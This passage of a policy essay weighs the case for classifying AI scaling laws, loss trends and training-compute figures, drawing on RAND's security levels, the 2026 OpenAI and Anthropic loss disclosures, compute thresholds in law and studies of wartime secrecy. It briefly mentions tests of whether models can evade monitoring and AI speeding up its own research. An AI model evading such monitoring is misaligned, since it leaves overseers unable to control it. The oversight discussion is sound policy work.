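The new constants fit the data much better than DeepMind's. DeepMind's formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although its own model and its other two methods supported 20. The corrected formula also gives about 20. DeepMind's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The same fault had produced error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding added to the error, because the paper printed one exponent as 0.28 while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849.

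The correction makes the exact constants less useful to a rival. Under DeepMind's constants, a rival who knew only the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would lose five to nine weeks of progress. The corrected formula puts the best ratio at about 18 for Chinchilla's budget and 16 for 10^26 operations. A rival who followed the rule, which nobody can make secret again, would then need less than 1 per cent more compute than at the best ratio, and would lose about two days.

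The chart that OpenAI published for GPT-4 hides less than it seems to. OpenAI's formula was L = aC^b + c, and the chart shows compute as a fraction x of GPT-4's total, C₄. Substituting xC₄ for C gives:

L = (aC₄^b)x^b + c

Someone who reads enough points off the chart can estimate b, c and the product in brackets. Only C₄, the model's training compute, is missing, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. If their estimate is twice the true value, they will think reaching any given loss takes twice as much compute as it does, but the shape of the curve will be right. The curve would still describe only OpenAI's training recipe and its private test set.

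### How long open reproductions took

The table gives the delay between some results from closed laboratories and their nearest open counterparts. Cerebras, a chip company, trained a family of open models by DeepMind's rule and fitted a power law to their losses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fitted its own law before training its first large open models. Like DeepMind, it found that parameters and training text should grow roughly in proportion, but it also found that the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower with better data. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with a chart showing that its scores rose with reinforcement-learning compute, but the compute axis had no numbers.

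| Closed laboratory's result | What it disclosed | Open counterpart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's scaling law, March 2022 | Formula, method and charts | Cerebras-GPT, April 2023 | About 12 months |
| The same law | The same | DeepSeek's scaling law, January 2024 | About 21 months |
| The same law | The same | *Chinchilla Scaling*, May 2024 | About 25 months |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Access to the model, but not its training method | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 4 months |
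| OpenAI's chart of o1's training, September 2024 | A curve without compute figures | Khatri and colleagues' law, October 2025 | About 13 months |

The delays after 2022 are weak evidence about secrecy, because DeepMind had published its method and others could use it. The delay was shortest for o1, even though OpenAI withheld the method behind it. A rival had a strong commercial reason to catch up, and anyone who used o1 could see that the approach worked.

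DeepSeek may not have worked entirely independently. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 partly by imitating o1. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of the model before R1, but outside analysts put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Four months is therefore evidence of how long a well-equipped rival takes. The 13 months that researchers took to publish a law for reinforcement learning is closer to the delay that withholding a forecast would cause, though other companies may have had such a law sooner without publishing it.

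### Keeping a few numbers inside a company

A company that wants to protect its own scaling law, as in the Laboratory case, must also prevent leaks. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They count discoveries about scaling laws among the algorithmic insights a company might want to protect.

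The study drew on consultations with 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and on longer interviews with eight people. The experts rated how feasible various attacks were and how well different defences would work. Most specialised in security, and only one in AI research. Their ratings are informed judgements, since nobody has a count of how often AI companies lose such secrets.

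A company can keep model weights, which are large files, on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, and some of the most important ideas are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation. A scaling law with three constants is easily that short. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident.

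The RAND framework has five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable opponent than the last.

| Level | Opponent | What changes at the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Ordinary security, but any employee may still be able to read the research |
| 2 | A professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
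| 3 | A criminal group of ten with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments and monitored transfers between them |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, and limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting and no remote work on the insights |

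Many companies probably have the first two levels already, and some defence contractors work at something like the third. At the fourth, researchers would have to report certain personal relationships, submit publications for review, follow strict rules on foreign travel and go through checks when leaving secure rooms. At the fifth, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might live on site. The buildings and vetting could take years to arrange and might need government help. Even then, RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the most determined states.

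The experts largely agreed about how much the top security levels would reduce productivity, but not about whether the protection was worth it. Those from intelligence work mostly considered special buildings essential for defending against a state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the buildings were worth the money.

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's studies of both weights and insights, told AI Frontiers that top-level security for weights would restrict only small groups, because most staff don't need direct access to them. Securing a training recipe would restrict more people, since many engineers have to use it, but only the people planning large runs need a scaling law's constants. A company might hold those few people to stricter rules without moving its whole staff to a secure site. It would still need people willing to accept the rules, and the policy researcher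 Dean Ball expects that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

The people who plan runs must also share their conclusions with others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartments with a fictional researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how it affects a secret recipe's efficiency. At level 3, she receives a summary of that relationship without the recipe's techniques. This protects the recipe, but a relationship between data and efficiency is itself close to a scaling forecast. Finance staff and hardware buyers need similar summaries. Compartments can therefore hide the forecast's constants from most employees, but many will still learn roughly what it predicts.

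Computer-security researchers have long warned against "security by obscurity", the belief that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the warning to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy.

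This advice fits a forecast imperfectly, because a forecast does not defend anything. But a leaked scaling law can't be replaced like a stolen cipher key, because a company can't change how its models scale. A government that restricted a scaling law would therefore be unwise to base its safety plans on rivals not knowing it.

### What small models cannot settle

The American government once tested how far outsiders could get with public information. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb without using any secrets. Robert Selden joined them the next year. The National Security Archive records that the committee supervising the Nth Country Experiment communicated with them only in writing, to avoid giving anything away through facial expressions. The physicists' work was Restricted Data from the start,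 although all their sources were public.

After about three years, the physicists had designed a plutonium bomb. James Frank, the laboratory scientist who edited the final report, told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded, but that probably not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime designers, they also knew that a bomb was possible.

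In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that the episode proves much. Two reviewers at Livermore ran detailed calculations that disagreed with the physicists' predictions, and thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The government has kept most of the evaluation secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the design would have worked. A paper design was also far from a weapon, since a plutonium plant alone would have cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run.

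The physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without testing. Wellerstein explains that American and Soviet designers could trust their weapons because they had adjusted their equations to the results of thousands of test explosions. Someone who works from published physics can write similar equations but would not know how far to trust them.

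This is also the best argument that a company could keep the scaling law secret in the Laboratory case. An outsider can fit a formula to small models, but only a very large training run will show whether it still holds at that scale. The next table compares the losses that DeepMind's formula predicts, using the more precise constants from its source file, with those the corrected formula predicts.

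| Model | DeepMind's formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 trillion tokens (about 10^26 operations) | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The formulas agree almost exactly for the small model, but by 10^26 operations they differ by 0.08, more than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues could tell the formulas apart because they had data from 240 runs. Their own formula is still uncertain, because its floor has a standard error of 0.03, about half of the 0.06 that it predicts above the floor for the largest model in the table. Someone with only small models doesn't know the actual loss at that size, which a company learns by training such a model.

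A rival who obtained the company's leaked constants would find them just as hard to check. They might be out of date, or the company might have planted them. RAND's level 4 includes deliberate misinformation, which helps a company trace leaks. Beria's suspicion of the British report shows how a genuine secret can go unused when the recipient can't verify it.

The law might not have to stay secret for long, either, because it describes one training recipe, which the company will probably change within a few years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the advantage from an insight can last anywhere from weeks to years, depending on the insight. A company that tells few people the law and frequently replaces it has a reasonable chance of keeping the exact constants from a rival with little compute.

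A company is much less likely to be able to hide a forecast's general conclusion, that more compute will bring further gains, than its details. If a company that knows its own scaling results keeps ordering larger clusters, outsiders can infer that it expects further gains. They can also test each model it releases. A rival with comparable compute can see from its own large training runs whether gains are slowing. The argument that outsiders cannot verify a forecast therefore supports keeping it secret from developers who lack large clusters. Those developers are also the least able to use a scaling law, and RAND makes a similar point about stolen training recipes.

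### Who would wait, and for how long

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to combine these routes. The July 2026 paper models the release of AI weights and asks how long each group would take to find an adequate substitute if the developer withheld them. Each route has a rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that it succeeds. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

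average wait = 1 / (rate of route 1 + rate of route 2 + ...)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leak of a scaling law would take 24 months on average to reach anyone who wanted it, and that a restriction stopped leaks completely.

| Group | Average wait to fit its own law | Wait with leaks | Wait without leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 1 month | 0.96 months | 1 month |
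| New developer with many chips | 12 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Regulator without a cluster | No prospect of doing so | 24 months | Indefinite |

In this illustration, perfect secrecy would delay the established developer's access to the forecast by about a day and the new developer's by four months. The regulator would never get the forecast unless the law gave it access. The actual delays are unknown, and the ways of obtaining a forecast may not be independent, since a partial leak can make it easier for a rival to fit its own scaling law.

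Commey reaches a similar result for model weights. Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the paper's baseline, Commey assumes for illustration that an adversary takes 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and a defender takes 1.43. After a year, the adversary then has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defender has a 50 per cent chance.

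Commey does not conclude that developers should always release weights. Open weights also help opportunists, who could misuse a model but could not steal or build one, and a developer can't recall weights after releasing them. The concern about opportunists hardly applies to forecasts, because someone without a cluster can do very little with a scaling law. The remaining reason to keep forecasts secret is that they could help a new developer with many chips.

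AI systems that do research would shorten that developer's wait. They can write training code, choose the small runs and fit the curves, though the runs still take time on the chips. Suppose the new developer's 12 months consist of eight months of staff work and four of computing. If AI halved the staff work, the developer could fit its own law in eight months. The average wait would be six months with leaks and eight without, so perfect secrecy would add two months instead of four. In the University case, the computing takes little time, and AI could remove most of the delay. In the Laboratory case, the large run would set a lower limit on the delay. Better AI research assistants could reduce that limit only by reducing the computing that the run needs or by getting more reliable forecasts from small runs.

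AI assistants also make leaks harder to prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access to a company's code may show employees information they lack permission to see. At level 4, they would ban coding assistants that run on outside servers. A company could run its own assistants inside each compartment, but an assistant that helps plan the next large training run would need access to the forecast's constants.

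## What outside oversight would lose

Even if secrecy delayed some rivals by weeks or months, legislators would have to weigh that delay against what everyone else would lose. Officials, independent researchers and voters need data on AI progress to judge how soon stronger models will arrive and whether developers are keeping their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss trends in late 2026, so the Loss-trend case has a record of what outsiders did with the data.

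### OpenAI's losses and a proposal for limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Newer models were below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. As the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the geometric average probability that a model assigns to the right token rises from about 37 to 47 per cent.

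Pachocki conceded that the figures gave competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify publication. He did not publish the compute behind each model. His judgement deserves some weight, because he knows better than most people what a rival could do with the numbers. However, publishing a falling loss curve is also good publicity for a company.

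Pachocki wanted the industry to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, a proposal quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

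Two days later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of the 13 models. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio could range from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

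At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in just over six. At the older rate, these declines would take between 2.7 and 3.6 years. An agency planning new safety tests would want to know which is more likely, and before 22 November nobody outside OpenAI could have made the calculation. The newer rate is based on less than a year of models, so it may not last.

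### What caused the jump

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that public facts already explained most of the acceleration. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2, enough time for another very large training run. Epoch AI had also publicly forecast that GPT-6 would probably need much more compute than GPT-5, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly without expanding their whole compute budgets.

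If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and its progress should slow once it has used up its backlog of ideas and spare hardware. If AI systems had instead begun to speed up training research, the faster progress could continue or accelerate. Regulators would want to respond very differently to each. gw says METR should have included the first explanation as a null hypothesis, but doesn't claim it is certain. The objection also weakens the case for secrecy, because a rival who already knew these facts would have learned less from the chart.

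Figures for training compute would do the most to settle the disagreement. Suppose OpenAI's loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and, as in the 2022 formula, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor. The improvement is then equivalent to about 6 times the compute if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, and about 60 times if it is 0.6. If OpenAI published the compute for each model, outsiders could compare models that used similar amounts and attribute differences in loss to the training recipe, including the data.

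Outsiders also questioned the measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the chart for the change. The newer method usually produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress around 2024 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small.

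Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which could lower their loss on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested a related question on 19 reasoning models with public weights. The relationship between loss and capability was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This makes Ord's concern less serious but does not show that OpenAI's sample is sound.

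Two measures of what finished models can do, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no acceleration to match the one in the losses. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested a reason in an early research note on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and improvement there can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's loss trend by itself would have misled the public about when progress happened, and people could discover that only by comparing it with other data.

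### Loss as a speed limit

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December and published his company's curve, from the first Claude to its latest internal models. METR then updated its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic's curve therefore gives only modest support to the idea of an industry-wide acceleration.

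Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, partly because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's method splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,600, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim pointed out that without an adjustment, Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that the industry could easily adjust for this and that they had not yet made a specific proposal.

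Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing but sees three drawbacks in using loss as the limit, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Drawing on the same post, Lorica adds that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

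Some of Kaplan's evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

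Ivanov found that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If this result holds for the closed companies, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress, which might still be worthwhile. Ivanov is unsure that it does hold, particularly if the limit pushed every developer towards other kinds of training.

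A developer could also cheat. Ivanov describes a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Real cheating would have to be less obvious, and an outsider would need the developer's data and test to catch it.

Any limit on a model's loss would make scaling forecasts more important. A company would need one to plan a training run that ends just short of the limit, and an inspector would need one to tell whether a planned run would cross it. If a law made those forecasts secret, only people with clearance could check whether a company intended to comply.

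Kaplan would instead track a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because much of this concerns models that nobody outside them can use.

This exchange took less than two weeks, and secrecy would have prevented important parts of it. Kaplan needed OpenAI's losses to make his table. A secrecy law with an exception for regulators would probably exclude a competitor's chief scientist, although few people are better qualified to find weaknesses in OpenAI's proposal. Ivanov needed only public models, as in the University case, but the broad definition of "Restricted AI Data" would have covered that work too. Officials with confidential access might have found some of the same problems, since the importance of reinforcement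 learning was already well known.

### Laws that count operations

Several laws use compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure.

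Compute is a convenient measure for legislators because a developer can calculate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model. But a compute threshold makes sense only if more compute reliably produces stronger models, and the best public evidence for that is in the scaling-law papers of 2020 and 2022. If the government had made those papers secret, legislators would have had to rely on assurances from officials or the companies they were regulating.

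Officials also need to know how quickly a threshold goes out of date. The EU's Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model just above California's threshold today could have an equally capable successor below the lower European threshold within about 15 months.

This may already be happening. On 4 December Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from the company that this figure includes reinforcement learning. By that count, most 2026 Claude models would not be frontier models under California's definition. Anthropic might still have duties in California because of larger models. Vladimir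 Nesov, an outside analyst who replied to backslashN, thinks that the company's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations.

Outsiders had guessed much higher. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's statement, he considered a figure four times lower and cut his estimate of the models' active size from 650 billion to 450 billion parameters. Such a mistake also distorts estimates of how quickly methods are improving, because someone who overestimates a model's compute attributes to hardware gains that came from methods. If the overestimate is threefold, those gains amount to more than seven months of progress at the sixfold rate.

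Outside estimates for other companies' models may be just as bad. Ritchie's central complaint in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) is that companies know their training compute but won't publish it. Epoch AI's estimates can be off by a factor of 30, and it has none for about half the models on its chart, mostly those at the frontier. A 30-fold error amounts to nearly two years of progress at the sixfold rate. Ritchie argues that the public should care because progress that depends on compute is limited by the time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power grids, while progress from better methods has far fewer physical limits.

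Published totals would still need careful definitions. Chips can perform more operations per second if they use less precise numbers, and Nesov was unsure which precision Anthropic's total assumed. A company could state the precision alongside its total without revealing its training recipe.

### Access for regulators and evaluators

A supporter of secrecy can accept all this and propose a compromise that lets regulators and approved evaluators, but not the public, see the forecasts, losses and compute figures. Rivals would not learn a company's exact scaling constants, and someone independent could still check what the company told the government.

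Existing transparency laws already partly do this. California lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Developers covered by the EU's AI Act must give officials technical documentation on request, including training compute, and the officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Ritchie writes that a handful of regulators already know how much compute the companies use. An official might therefore know that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold while the public believed otherwise.

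METR's study of Anthropic shows how well confidential access works for an independent evaluator. METR staff spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published a redacted report in November 2026. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI plausibly caused the increase. The company had said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this definition.

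The published version gave readers enough information to disagree with the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), later proposed a different explanation for the same data. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, in which case AI assistants need not have caused the doubling.

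Readers could not settle this from the public version. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways and had to guess the identity of models labelled only with numbers. In one version, dprkay fitted a single jump with the strong Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as fast as before, short of a doubling. dprkay wrote that METR had been allowed to share almost none of the relevant data.

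Nathan Calvin, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's losses, though he had no inside information. If he was right, the redactions hid a loss trend that Anthropic chose to publish a month later. A company removing its own trade secrets has little reason to consider whether the public needs them, and an evaluator that depends on the company's permission has limited power to object.

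Confidential access is still much better than none. The public learned more about Anthropic's internal progress from METR's report than outsiders could have worked out alone. Such access may be all that oversight needs for the exact constants in the Laboratory case, because an evaluator can check a company's forecast against the finished model and publish only how accurate it was. Confidential access works much less well for total compute and loss trends. Rivals gain less from these, and public debate about them has already exposed mistakes.

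Unlike a trade-secret exemption, a secrecy law would also let officials decide what gets published. Under an exemption, Pachocki and Kaplan could decide that the benefits of publishing outweighed the drawbacks. Under a law like the Atomic Energy Act, they would need an official's permission, and so would an evaluator who wanted to tell the public that a company's account was wrong.

### What people outside could not check

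Under the compromise, voters could read a regulator's conclusions but not test them. If a minister announced that progress had slowed and no new law was needed, several kinds of data would help the public judge that claim. Much of that data is already missing.

| Question | Data needed | What the public had in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is OpenAI's pretraining improving faster? | Losses on a fixed test | Losses for 13 models |
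| Did the improvement come from more hardware? | Training compute for each model | No figures from OpenAI |
| Does a Claude model pass a legal threshold? | Its total compute | A statement about most 2026 models, with none named |
| Has AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress? | Dated scores for internal models, and evidence of what caused the gains | A redacted report |

Voluntary promises are hard to check for the same reason. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concern about AI improving itself. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.018 every six weeks at its 2026 rate, so even a complete loss trend would barely reveal a delay that long. An outsider would also need to know whether staff had spent those weeks improving the training recipe, which could make up for the delay.

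Experts at competing companies and universities would lose the chance to find errors in one another's work. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks companies to publish data that would help outsiders judge whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development without more hardware. The answer depends partly on how a company measures progress, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A regulator who saw only the company's preferred calculation could easily miss this.

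Foreign governments would be even worse off, since they could not rely on another country's cleared evaluators. Treaty inspectors need to know how large a cluster to look for. A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations takes about 87,000 chips for 100 days if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a run of 10^26 takes about 29,000 chips for the same time. If inspectors believed Nesov's earlier estimate for Claude Opus and looked only for the larger cluster, they could miss one big enough to train a comparable model.

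backslashN drew this conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure and called it very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let countries share better training methods because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than its designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that the strongest models may still need 10^26 operations or more even with the newest methods. Both were working from one sentence about "most" of Anthropic's models. A government negotiating a treaty would need the actual figures for every leading developer, including those in countries it does not trust.

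## What secrecy costs science

Scientists build on one another's results and correct one another's mistakes, and secrecy makes both harder. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct DeepMind's scaling law only because DeepMind had published a chart of its training runs. Nobody has measured how much AI research loses when such results stay secret, but economists have studied several occasions when a government or a war cut researchers off from technical knowledge, and others when access improved.

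### Secret inventions

During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, roughly one for every 25 applications. The secret inventions included radar, codes and synthetic rubber. The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so secrecy might have lasted from a few months for an invention from 1945 to five years for one from 1940.

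Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure how longer secrecy affected later invention. He compared how often later patents cited secret patents and ordinary patents from the same year and technical class. Among firms without wartime research contracts, a secret invention from 1945 was nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a citation than one from 1940. Most of this gap came from patents filed three or four years after the invention, and it then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently keep inventors from building on the original ideas.

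He found no such effect for firms that had research contracts with the wartime science agency, or for all firms combined. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may explain why they lost less. An AI secrecy law that let approved companies exchange results would probably divide researchers in a similar way and do most of its harm to universities.

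Secrecy orders also made firms less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war. A firm's chance of patenting in a field in 1946–50, relative to the early 1930s, fell by about 2.7 percentage points for every ten percentage points of its wartime filings in that field that the office made secret. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms. Gross cannot be sure whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. They had also lost the chance to patent and sell their inventions, and someone who publishes a scaling law faces no close equivalent to that loss. The citation figures are therefore the better guide for AI.

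The policy did keep inventions secret. New technical words from secret patents became common in books and other patents only from 1945. How much the country as a whole lost is unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests the total loss was limited, but Gross had no clean comparison group to test this.

Wartime may also be a poor guide to ordinary research. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders on American patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so they examined the older public patents that the secret ones had built on. They matched 1,313 of these with 3,176 others of the same class and year that had received the same number of citations until the order began. While an order was in force, follow-on inventions appeared 40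 per cent less often for the 1,313 patents than for the matched ones. The orders lasted about four years on average, and some of the effect persisted after they ended.

This effect is larger than the one Gross found, and it suggests that hiding one result slows the whole line of work around it. But the estimate comes from matching, and officials did not choose inventions at random, so they may have picked technologies whose later development would have differed even without secrecy. De Rassenfosse and colleagues checked whether the decline only reflected a change in defence firms' patenting habits, and they found a similar decline among firms outside the defence industry.

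### A divided science and a wider library

In 1914 the First World War split science into two camps. A German chemistry journal that used to reach Harvard's library in about 26 days took around 500 days in 1917. After the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, and the boycott formally ended only in 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) estimates that the share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to the other camp's pre-war work did not show the same relative fall, so scientists probably cited fewer new papers because they had not seen them, rather than because they refused to cite an enemy.

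"Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production" compares scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from enemy countries before the First World War with scientists whose fields had relied on research from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who depended on the most cited 1 per cent of papers as for those who depended on the top 3 or 5 per cent.

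The war disrupted science in other ways too, but Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for changes specific to each camp and field, and when they left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. Their study cannot show what happens when a single kind of result disappears, because scientists lost journals, conferences and personal contact at once. A ban on publishing one company's constants would be a far smaller loss. Still, the finding about the top 1 per cent suggests that counting papers would understate the harm from a secrecy rule. Much later work depends on the 2020 and 2022 scaling-law papers, though they were only two among thousands.

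Research on improved access supports the same conclusion. Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to read American patents in full had to visit the Patent Office or one of a few libraries. Between 1975 and 1997 the office extended its network of patent libraries to every state. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) compared areas around the new patent libraries with areas around similar libraries that held other government documents. Patenting within 15 miles of a new patent library rose by 8 to 20 per cent, with 18 per cent as their preferred estimate. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where patents tend to contain specific and useful information.

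Libraries applied to join the network, some perhaps because their librarians expected local invention to rise, though patenting in the two groups of areas had been similar beforehand. Furman and colleagues also warn that easier copying could discourage companies from doing research. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Twenty-six Nobel laureates predicted that a later American law, which made the patent office publish applications sooner, would stifle invention, but an article from CEPR, a network of economists, reports that patenting and research spending rose.

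The patents in the new libraries were already public, but making them easier to read still had a measurable effect. Publishing a well-explained scaling law may therefore help others considerably, even if all its ingredients were already available. Supporters of secrecy can use the same finding, since rivals also benefit from easier access.

These percentages don't carry over directly to AI. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and AI researchers can repeat a small scaling study in weeks, whereas a chemist in 1917 had no substitute for a missing journal. The studies are still good evidence that secrecy harms research, even when researchers find ways around it.

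### Physicists who could not tell what was secret

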